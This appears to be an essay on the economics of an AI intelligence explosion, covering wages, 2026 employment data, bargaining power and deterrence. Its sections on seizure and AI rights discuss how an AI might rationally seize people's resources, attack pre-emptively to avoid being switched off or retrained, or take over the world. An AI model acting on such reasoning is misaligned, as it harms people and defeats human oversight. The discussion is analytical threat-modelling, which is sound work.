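Work that machines can never do is not enough to protect wages, though. If each year machines learn a fixed share of the tasks that still need people, Korinek and Suh's formulas and values give these long-run results:

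| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to 0.5 |

Faster automation makes wages grow faster until the rate of automation reaches 9% a year, because up to that point there is enough capital for the newly automated tasks. Above that rate, investors can't build machines fast enough, and people crowd into the shrinking set of tasks that still require human labour. The exact threshold depends on how much people save and how easily one task can substitute for another.

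A government could try to stay near 9%. When Korinek and Suh simulated this in their 20-year scenario, the government didn't need to hold automation back until year 14. After that, wages kept growing instead of collapsing. Holding automation back reduced output only slightly at first, but the economy eventually gave up almost all the output it could have produced.

Scarce minerals make the outlook worse. If 10% of income goes to them, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and people lose their advantage over machines after 25 years.

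Automated research could raise wages again. After the collapse, the wage equals the general level of technology, A, so technology would have to become 2.8 times as good to bring the wage back from 0.5 to 1.4. An intelligence explosion could therefore shorten the period of low wages if it improved farming, building and medicine, but might not if it only produced better AI. Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to limit this growth eventually, but they don't model the two effects together.

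If chips can be used only for the tasks they were built for, a shortage of chips could make wages fall gradually even after a sudden breakthrough. When AI learns a large group of tasks overnight, there are no chips for those tasks yet, so people keep doing them at the old wage. Each new batch of chips replaces some of these workers, and wages gradually fall as the displaced workers look for other work. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, additional chips raise the value of other work and wages begin to recover. A software explosion would make the fall faster, because better software lets existing chips do the work of more people.

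### When only desk work becomes abundant

A software explosion could make programming, accounting and legal advice abundant long before there were enough robots to lay bricks or lift patients. Suppose an economy has 100 desk workers and 100 manual workers. Desk work, manual work and capital each receive a third of output, and there is no time to build more capital. The table shows wages as a percentage of their level before AI.

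| Situation | Desk wage | Manual wage |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes desk work ten times as plentiful | 22% | 215% |
| The same, but 20 desk workers retrain for manual work | 23% | 190% |
| The same, but all 100 desk workers retrain | Nobody left | 131% |
| Nobody retrains, and robots make manual work ten times as plentiful too | 46% | 46% |

Manual wages more than double at first, because builders have better designs and plans but there are no more builders. A desk worker who retrains early earns about eight times as much as those who stay in desk work. If everyone could retrain, they would all earn 31% more than before AI, even with no new equipment. Once robots make manual work as abundant as desk work, both wages fall to 46% of their level before AI, as in the first example.

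Retraining might take years, and a 55-year-old accountant may be unable to do heavy work. Manual wages might not rise in every trade. A hairdresser whose customers are mostly office workers would lose business as those customers' pay fell. If the owners of AI spent their new income on factories, builders and electricians would gain much more than hairdressers.

Korinek and Suh suggest that economists could model desk and manual workers separately, but they don't do so themselves. They think AI is likely to affect much manual work in a similar way to desk work, because robotics is progressing. If robots become good and cheap soon after AI takes over desk work, manual workers may have little time to benefit.

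### How long AI would need human hands

Until there are enough robots, AI could direct people to build the factories that make them. It might plan the work on a building site hour by hour and talk a former accountant through wiring a socket. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical output will rise tenfold during this stage.

Manual workers would produce more and could earn more, at least if several employers competed for them. But if AI could guide beginners through skilled work, an experienced electrician might lose much of her advantage over them even as pay for manual work rose overall.

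The length of this stage depends on how many capable robots exist at the start and how quickly their number grows. The table shows how long robots would take to do as much manual work as people. In one column, the number of robots doubles every year, as *The Industrial Explosion* projects for automated factories. In the other, it at first grows no faster than electricity generation does in Binder's estimates. The starting amounts are only assumptions.

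| Manual work robots do at the start, compared with people | If robots double every year | If the first doubling takes 4 years, the second 2 and the rest 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 14 years |

The slower estimates may be too long, because people working under AI direction could also build robots. If robots started at 1% and human-run factories multiplied their number by ten in three years, yearly doubling would take them from 10% to 100% in a little over three more. A stage of about six years seems plausible, although three or fourteen years would also fit the published doubling times.

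In the example with 100 workers of each kind, manual wages would remain above their old level until robots did about twice as much manual work as people. Robots would reach that point after their output had matched people's and then doubled roughly once more. A worker who retrained at the start could therefore be well paid for several years, but not for a whole career.

### Employment evidence in 2026

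Some researchers think AI has already reduced hiring for desk jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They found that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others.

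Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Young workers fell behind mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and firms did not cut base pay. In the growth models, by contrast, everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. If desk work suddenly lost much of its value, firms might hire few people for years before making any large pay cuts.

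Freelancers' pay may respond sooner, because they agree a new price for each job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labour platform, which found that four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The report also cites other research that found demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

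Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a sudden rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They used a national survey and compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, because graduate unemployment always rises in summer. The rate was 7.3%, according to Infobae's news report *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had been 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024.

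Unemployment among recent graduates also hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

The payroll and survey results can both be right. A graduate who works in a shop because she can't find a programming job lowers employment in exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller gap in national surveys.

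Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. The Harvard economist David Deming points out that hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). He suspects the cause is remote work, which makes beginners less attractive to hire. The New York Fed likewise found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people could do remotely. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates.

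Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for remote work and for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT was released. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and remote work, which partly supports Deming. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees too, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI. AI may well have reduced hiring in some occupations, but it probably isn't the main reason that young people in general are having trouble finding work.

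None of this tests what would happen after a sudden explosion. AI has not yet multiplied the supply of labour across most desk jobs, let alone manual ones, so investors haven't had to equip a workforce ten times as large. Steady jobs and pay don't rule out an explosion either. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so the early years could look much like business as usual. Clearer signs would be pay for manual work rising far above pay for desk work, or a sharp rise in the returns on existing machines and buildings.

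## When seizing resources pays better than trade

Ricardo's examples assume that nobody can take property without its owner's consent. If that assumption fails, a leader that wants a mining company's copper can buy the copper or take the mine. A leader that controlled a government could take the mine without violence by changing the law to make itself the owner. This would use few resources and damage nothing.

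### The seizure condition

Taking pays better than trading when

V − C > g / r

V is the value to the leader of what it takes. C is the cost of taking it, including weapons, damage and any punishment. The leader gains g a year from trade and could earn a yearly return of r on other investments. If the trade would go on forever, its present value is g/r, the sum the leader would have to invest today to earn g a year.

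At a return of 5%, a gain of 1 a year is worth 20, because 20 invested at 5% pays 1 a year. At a return of 100%, the same gain is worth only 1. Suppose a mining company owns machines and refined metal worth 10 to the leader, which would have to spend 4 to take them. Seizing them would leave the leader 6 better off, and it compares that gain with the value of continuing to trade.

| Yearly return the leader can earn | Value of gaining 1 a year from trade | Better choice for the leader |
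|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Trade |
| 10% | 10 | Trade |
| 20% | 5 | Seize |
| 100% | 1 | Seize |

The leader switches from trading to seizing at a return of about 17%. Binder's automated economy, which doubles in about a year, has a return far above that. At such returns, machines today are worth more to the leader than a small gain every year, so it can switch without becoming any greedier or more hostile.

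Fast growth makes only some things more tempting to seize. A field that yields a fixed crop worth 1 a year also falls in value from 20 to 1. Chips, power stations and refined metal keep their value because the leader can use them at once to build more. Trade would keep its value too if its gains grew almost as fast as the leader's economy, but the gains from buying human work can't grow that fast because the number of people hardly changes.

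A leader can also trade now and seize the mine later. If its lead is growing, seizure may cost 1 next year instead of 4, so even a leader that intends to take the mine may keep buying copper until then. The owners might foresee this and want to act while they still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the leader would like to promise restraint but nobody could enforce the promise once the leader was stronger.

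### Conflict and forced labour

Jack Hirshleifer's *The Paradox of Power* (1991) models two sides that each divide their effort between making things and fighting over them, and that split their combined output according to how much each puts into fighting. The poorer side often catches up with the richer one, because it gives up less by fighting. In a simple version of the model, both sides end up with the same income even if one starts with up to three times the other's resources.

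The result changes when force is more decisive. The table uses Hirshleifer's formulas for a case where the leader starts with 1,000 units and the rest of society starts with 1 unit, all of which it puts into fighting.

| Share won by a side that spends twice as much as its rival | What the leader spends on fighting | What the rest of society ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times its rival's | 31 | 31 |
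| 4 times its rival's | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 16 times its rival's | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 64 times its rival's | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The weaker side does surprisingly well in the first three rows, but mainly because the model assumes it could seize anything the leader produces. The model also assumes that a unit of spending buys both sides the same amount of force. If each unit the leader spent bought 1,000 times as much force, the rest of society would end up with only about 1 even in the first row. A leader that could also keep its factories out of reach would have little to fear from the rest of society.

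Stergios Skaperdas showed in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) that two sides can live in peace without laws to protect their property. But if only one side finds it worthwhile to arm, it can dominate the other and take the larger share without a fight. He also found that, other things being equal, the side that is less useful in production has more power, since it gives up less by arming. This would help people against a leader that was ahead only in production, but not against one that was as far ahead in weapons as in production.

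A leader might want to seize people's work as well as their property. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who can pay for guards or other means of force to make refusing a job worse for workers. More coercion makes people work harder but lowers the combined welfare of workers and employer. Employers use more coercion when the work is more valuable and less when workers have better alternatives. This helps explain why a shortage of labour has sometimes raised wages and sometimes led to serfdom.

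The danger of forced labour would therefore be greatest while building AI's factories still took many human workers. Their work would be valuable to the leader, and their alternatives might be getting worse as AI took over desk jobs. Once robots could do the work more cheaply, the leader would have no reason to force anyone to do it, though it might still want the land people lived on.

### Why a large advantage is tempting

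Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that the abilities that make an AI a good trading partner also make people's resources tempting to it. In the cat-video trade from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI saves only 10 joules by buying a video instead of using 20 to make one. But if it took the 10,000 joules that the person uses for each video, it could make 500 videos.

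Comparative advantage explains why the AI would rather trade with the person than leave them alone, but not why it would rather trade with them than rob them. Armstrong concludes that trade helps people who are already somewhat protected, either because the AI doesn't want to rob them or because they have a good chance of defeating it, but that trade doesn't protect anyone by itself.

In Armstrong's example, a person with enough energy to make 100 videos a day has enough for the AI to make 50,000. If the world were to last only one day, he says, the AI would try to seize that energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, and it would accept worse odds if the world lasted longer.

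Those odds don't account for the trade that the AI would lose. A day's trade saves it up to 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos. If any attempt at seizure ended the trade, the AI would need at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. A longer future wouldn't change this, because it would multiply the gains from trade and from seizure equally. The AI would need even better odds if people could punish it for failing. Armstrong's main point still holds, since an AI that far ahead might easily have a better chance than 1 in 1,000.

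He also explains why rich countries rarely invade poorer ones today. They are seldom better at everything, and certainly not 500 times better. Wars do damage, and voters and officials may refuse to support them. Much of a country's value is also in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have trouble using. Similarly, an AI company trying to seize ASML would need the cooperation of engineers who know how to keep the machines running, but it could use copper and sunlight without anyone's cooperation.

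### The 2008 argument about total war

Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in 2008. He imagined an AI that cared nothing for people and was the only one to have advanced nanotechnology. If sharing and trading were worth 10 to it and taking over the universe were worth 1,000, he thought it would obviously choose to take over.

He was responding to *Total Tech Wars*, in which Hanson warned that people could bring about a total war by expecting one. Hanson used the term for a war in which a side believes that its opponent will accept only complete victory and that neither can gain except at the other's expense. Such a war may not look like one at first, because the best strategy can be to grow quietly for years and build weapons only at the end.

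Under the seizure condition, this fear could be self-fulfilling. At a return of 5%, the leader in the mining example valued future trade at 20 and had no reason to seize anything. If it came to believe that others had a 20% chance each year of attacking and ending the trade, it would value that trade at only about 3. Seizing the mine for a net gain of 6 would then look better, even if nobody had been planning an attack.

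Hanson thought big new technologies encouraged this fear because they made it less certain who would win, which gave hope to those who were behind and frightened those who were ahead. He also pointed to the many government projects that had wasted money trying to win a supposed technological race. In his view, governments overestimate both the benefits of being first and the harm of letting someone else lead.

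Yudkowsky replied that expectations matter only in some cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody will come to dominate, even if everyone keeps their technology secret. If it is steeper, one group can pull ahead when others refuse to share, and Hanson's warning applies. But if progress includes sudden enough jumps, someone will eventually be able to take over no matter how much everyone shares. He thought nanotechnology was probably the second case and AI the third. Hanson said he still hadn't seen the argument that AI was so different from every earlier technology. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this, because it is still unclear whether AI research can keep accelerating on its own.

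In *Singletons Rule OK*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had assumed a large jump in one group's abilities would lead straight to total war. A group able to rule the world, he argued, would not necessarily use that power to kill or starve people. He was more afraid of a future without any central authority, in which many powerful groups could attack one another. They would waste enormous resources on defence and race to grab whatever nobody yet owned. He preferred either a well-designed AI or a constitutional system under majority control that could enforce a few basic rules everywhere.

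Hanson granted that people might want such an authority if they could choose what kind. But he said that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like declaring war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't attacked anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket.

Hanson then compared the situation to a person stepping on an ant. The person might not consider this a war, but he could be badly hurt if he revealed his intention and had underestimated the ant. A group that wrongly thinks it has a decisive lead might therefore start a conflict it can't win.

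### Whether the law of the strong protects the weak

Hanson bases his hope for peace on law. In *Total Tech Wars*, he observed that most conflicts occur within "systems of peace and property", where the winners seldom harm others much by spending what they have won. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether people and machines obey the same laws.

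He reasons that powerful groups need law to deal with one another, because they lend money, sign long contracts and own property that others could take. If they let someone rob a weak owner, each of them has to worry that it will be robbed next. Retired people today keep their savings even though they no longer work and couldn't defend those savings by force, partly because cancelling their claims would frighten other savers.

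But powerful groups can also agree on a law that leaves the weak out. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court refused to recognise titles to land that private buyers had bought directly from Native American nations, reasoning that only the government could acquire such land. Settlers went on buying, selling and mortgaging land among themselves with the protection of the courts. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for recognising one another's claims in Africa, without any African rulers taking part.

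In both cases, the powerful could easily tell who was inside the agreement. AI owners could draw a similar line around people who had no advanced AI. They would find this harder if ownership were mixed. For example, if human pension funds owned part of every power company and had lent money to every AI firm, cancelling their claims would disrupt contracts among the powerful as well.

Hanson's argument also requires several powerful parties that need courts to settle their disputes. A single leader with no equals would not have that need. But if the leader were a company, its shareholders would still depend on property law for their claim to it, so they would have a strong reason to resist managers, or an AI, that wanted to put the company above the law.

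### Property and contract rights for AI

When the leader is an AI, the law may give it less reason to keep the peace than a company has. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system is now the property of its developer, who can switch it off, retrain it or take anything it earns. An AI with its own goals would have reason to attack before its developer did any of this, and people who expected an attack would have reason to switch it off first.

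Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, illustrate this with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is what the AI gets, and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

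Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI could then trade people a vaccine for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, and both sides profit from each one. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more to each than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking.

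They argue that merely giving an AI the right not to be switched off would be less effective than contracts, which give people a reason to keep their word. Respecting that right would burden people, who might later withdraw it, so the AI would have little reason to trust them.

The total of 1,667 exchanges leaves out discounting, so a gain far in the future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but at a high enough rate of return, even endless daily trade isn't enough. If the two sides trade once a day forever, the exchanges are worth about 22,000 to each of them at a yearly return of 5%, but only about 1,600 at 100%. Above roughly 24%, they are worth less than 5,000 however long the trade continues. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, then, the original dilemma returns unless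 the exchanges become more valuable or more frequent.

Rights don't guarantee peace even when attacking brings a lower return. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected peace from the other, but would still want to attack if it expected an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose granting rights early, while people could still easily control the AI, to show that people meant to keep the peace.

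The destruction war causes gives both sides another reason to compromise. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful split that gave both more than 40% would be better for both. But if the leader had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1%, the leader would expect about 98% from fighting and would accept peace only if the rest of society kept less than 2%.

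Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal for AI rights to AI of moderate power, which could do great harm but would risk a great deal by attacking. They say rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity with little loss to itself and had no use for trade. Trade in human work also would not restrain an AI whose main shortage was energy, since people need energy to live.

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI buy what it needed to become unbeatable. The proposal would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons. This makes the proposal hard to apply to an intelligence explosion, which consists of AI improving itself. The peace would last only if people could still supervise that process.

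### European conquest and European trade

Some research suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trade. In an experiment they also cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both studies, neither group could simply take everything the other had. Many contests during Europe's overseas expansion were much less equal, and the Europeans sometimes traded for centuries and sometimes took what they wanted.

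The English East India Company first traded in Bengal and later seized its revenue. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine before it could trade again. The company sought profit throughout, but by the middle of the next century the empire was breaking up and force had become much easier to use. The company defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. It had been paying for Indian cloth largely with silver from abroad, and now it could pay with the Bengalis' own taxes.

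In West Africa, conquest stayed difficult for longer. Europeans traded from coastal forts for about four centuries, because strong African states controlled the interior and disease killed many newcomers. In the early nineteenth century, nearly half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. Quinine, steamships and machine guns then made conquest far easier. European governments controlled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. The earlier trade also involved violence, since much of it was in enslaved people whom others had seized.

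Where Europeans could already use force easily, the outcome depended more on what they wanted. The Hudson's Bay Company wanted furs, and it needed Native hunters who knew the land and the animals. It traded with them for two centuries after its founding in 1670. English settlers further south wanted farmland, which they could use without the people living there, and they drove many of those people out.

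The people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, had nutmeg, which then grew almost nowhere else. They sold it to Dutch, English and Asian merchants until 1621, when the Dutch East India Company conquered the islands to get a monopoly. The Dutch killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants and brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees. The islanders' skill at growing nutmeg didn't save them, because the Dutch could replace them.

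Spain needed few resources to conquer Mexico and Peru, for reasons similar to those in the later conquests of Africa and Bengal. Epidemics had weakened the defenders, and local enemies of the Aztecs and Incas joined the Spanish. The Spanish wanted silver but needed people to mine it, so they forced villages to send workers. Trade with the outside world expanded greatly, but the miners had little say in its terms.

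Europeans ruled much of the Americas by 1700, before the Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth and without an economy thousands of times as large as everyone else's. A leader in AI might likewise seize many resources well before it could outproduce the rest of the world, unless other states could deter it. While it still needed chip engineers and builders, it would have some of the Hudson's Bay Company's reasons to keep trading. Once machines could do their work, people who held land or minerals would be in a position more like the Banda islanders'.

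## What bargaining power the rest of society keeps

Suppose a mining company owns copper that the leader wants, and seizing the mine would cost the leader more than it gained. The two sides then have to agree on a price, and either can walk away. In the standard model of two-party bargaining, each side receives

outside option + share × surplus

The surplus is how much more a deal is worth to the two sides together than their outside options. Economists often assume that the sides split it equally, though a side that is hurt less by waiting may get more than half.

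For example, suppose a deal between the leader and the rest of society yields 100. Without a deal, the leader would have 60 and the rest of society 20, so the surplus from the deal is 20. Each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus, so the leader gets 70 and the rest of society gets 30.

The leader's AI then improves until it could produce 98 alone, and a deal would yield 120. The surplus shrinks to 2, and the rest of society receives 21. Total output has grown by 20%, but the rest of society's income has fallen by 30%. The table shows some other changes to the first case.

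| Situation | Deal yields | Leader alone | Rest of society alone | Rest of society receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 100 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Leader can do almost everything itself | 120 | 98 | 20 | 21 |
| Leader can't replace a vital supplier | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Outsiders have fairly good AI of their own | 100 | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Leader can seize most of what it wants | 100 | 90 | 5 | 7.5 |

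Outsiders do better when the leader can't easily replace them, or when they can live well without it. The leader's ability to seize things hurts outsiders because it raises the leader's outside option and lowers theirs.

The formula treats the rest of society as one bargainer, but it is made up of many. Most of the 30 might go to the shareholders of a few chip makers. A farmer in Kenya has no chips to withhold, and the strong position of a company like ASML doesn't help him unless somebody taxes ASML and sends him some of the money.

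### Chips, electricity and land

The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could stop exports of chips or chipmaking machines. An embargo would slow the leader's growth until it could replace those suppliers, which would probably take several years. But the leader would keep the chips it already had, and better software would get more work out of them. Refusing to supply spare parts and repairs would hurt the leader sooner, because any chip factories it controlled would need both.

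Embargoes are also expensive for the countries that impose them, so suppliers may prefer to sell while prices are high. If they wait to impose one until the leader is far ahead, it may be too late. In RAND's simulations, limiting the leader's supplies once an explosion was under way rarely prevented a hundredfold income gap.

Fast growth weakens any threat of temporary harm. In the Forethought example of a sudden end to trade, every country's output falls to a third. If the United States produced 60 out of a world total of 100, it would have 20 without a deal and the other countries would have about 13. If the two sides bargained over one year's output and split the surplus from a deal equally, the United States would get only 53, less than it was already producing. But an economy that doubled every week would soon make up the lost output, so the United States would have little reason to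 pay anyone to avoid the loss.

Governments can also refuse to connect data centres to the electricity grid, and Texas paused such connections in 2026. A pause delays new data centres but leaves existing ones running, and companies can avoid it by building in another state or generating their own power.

Suppose a site is worth 20 to the leader, and its owner could earn 4 from another use. If no other site will do, an equal split of the surplus gives the owner 12. If ten owners have equally good sites and the leader needs only one, they will undercut each other until the price is close to 4. They could get the price back to 12 by acting together, but each would be tempted to offer a lower price.

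### Human work

As long as AI needs people to build and repair things, those people can refuse to work. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes this as a veto over the political order, since those in power depend on other people to survive and live well. People would lose this veto if AI ran the factories, drove the trucks and fought the wars.

A strike by builders and electricians could be very effective during the stage when AI directs human labour, which might last about six years. If the leader's factories were doubling every year, a three-month halt to all construction would leave it with 16% less industry than it would otherwise have had, even years later. If a rival were close behind, the leader might pay a lot to avoid that.

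The strikers would have to stay united while AI trained former accountants to replace them. Every new robot would also make the next strike less effective. A union that expected this might therefore do better to ask for shares in the company than for a pay rise that would end with the job.

### Customers and investors

As long as AI companies still need revenue, customers could threaten a boycott, but one would be hard to organise. For example, a law firm that stopped using AI would lose business to firms that kept using it.

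Investors have the most influence just before they hand over their money. They can ask for shares, seats on the board or limits on what the company does. Once they have paid, they depend on company law to enforce those terms. They could still refuse to invest again, but a leader that made its own chips and electricity might not seek more investment.

### Competition between AI companies

The rest of society does much better when several AI companies compete to trade with it. Suppose two companies with equally good AI compete for a deal worth 100, and each would have 60 if the other won. If one offers the rest of society 30, the other gains by offering 31, because it would keep 69 instead of 60. They outbid each other until the rest of society gets 40 and the winner keeps 60, the same as if it had lost.

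This is why Davidson expected German manufacturers to keep most of the gains if American AI companies competed to help them. Forethought points out that if the US government banned the sales, the customers might go to Chinese competitors. Rivalry between countries therefore limits what a government can withhold, as long as its rivals can sell something nearly as good.

But competition can't restore a surplus that has disappeared. If a deal yields 120 and each company could produce 98 alone, the rest of society gets only 22 when two companies compete for the deal, compared with 21 when there is one company.

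Competition ends if one company's lead widens by itself, if the companies merge or fix prices, or if a government takes them over. It could also end more slowly. Davidson wonders whether American companies might instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy new technology, or buy up most of the world's factories over time. If they bought the factories, the German manufacturers would earn a great deal at first but lose their bargaining position once they had sold.

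### Courts and regulators

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. It can demand information from a company, order it to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers can make a foreign company give up roughly as much as the European market is worth to it. A company that earns 15 a year in Europe will probably comply with a new rule that costs it 10, but it will leave if the rule costs 20. A leader that had stopped selling to anyone would have no European sales to lose, though it might still have data centres or suppliers there that governments could act against.

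The US government has far more power over American companies, because it can arrest their managers and seize their buildings. In September 2026 it chose a voluntary agreement instead, when President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its measures concern how companies manage their AI and do not address who receives the income from it.

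Courts lose their power over a leader that can ignore their orders or rewrite the law. If the leader is the government, citizens have to rely on judges whose orders the government itself carries out.

### Military deterrence

Countries with strong armed forces can threaten the country that leads in AI, even if it no longer needs to trade with them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. The sabotage might mean secretly spoiling a training run, or destroying data centres if that failed. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they proposed that states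 make clear how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens in the data centres.

A believable threat of sabotage lowers the leader's outside option. Suppose that without a deal, the rest of society would attack, leaving the leader with 50 instead of 98, and the leader would retaliate, leaving the rest of society with 5 instead of 20. With a deal still worth 120, the rest of society would receive 37.5 instead of 21. Carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, but making it raises the rest of society's income as long as the leader believes it.

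The threat has to come before the leader has won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing the race to AGI with a nuclear stand-off. A nuclear first strike pays only if the attacker's gain is more than

(I + (1 − π) · D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can fire back, D is the damage if it does fire back, and I is the cost of trying. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a first strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 1,020 when π is 50%, or 9,100 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore help to deter attacks. A country that lost the race to AGI would have no such weapons, because in this model the winner dominates it in every field. MAIM is meant to avoid this problem by threatening sabotage during the race instead of retaliation afterwards.

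Governments would then have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they can watch a rival's chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could also mistake preparations for an ordinary cloud service for a bid for superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Spying on many separate laboratories is difficult, and spies who learn enough to measure a rival's progress may also be able to copy it. Faster AI progress also leaves a government less time to check what it has seen.

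*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to slow AI but not stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, the only remaining deterrent would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A leader would presumably use its AI to protect its computers, so its rivals might lose their least violent options first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue again in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and they present mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to make those threats less dangerous. The argument is plausible for great powers, but they would still need a way to know when a rival is about to win.

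A leader might also try to prevent an attack by showing that it wouldn't abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which one state sends a signal and the other decides whether to start a preventive war. If the second state would lose 30 units from war and 100 from domination, it will attack when it thinks the leader is more than 30% likely to dominate it.

To reassure the rest of society, the leader in AI has to do something that a ruthless leader would be unwilling to do, such as putting some of its chips under foreign control. A promise isn't enough, because a ruthless leader would make the same one. Its rivals can demand such a concession only while they could still seriously damage the leader.

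Most countries can't make such threats. They would depend on whatever the United States or China negotiated, and neither would have much reason to bargain for a country like Kenya.

### Whether governments would still need their citizens

In the leader's own country, AI could weaken the government's incentive to bargain for its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. It cites research that traces public education and wider political rights to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse an order or let someone else overthrow him. If AI generated the government's income and replaced its officials and guards, elections could continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters.

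*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Better schools don't bring such a state much more revenue, so it has less reason to build them. AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its wells and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

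The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

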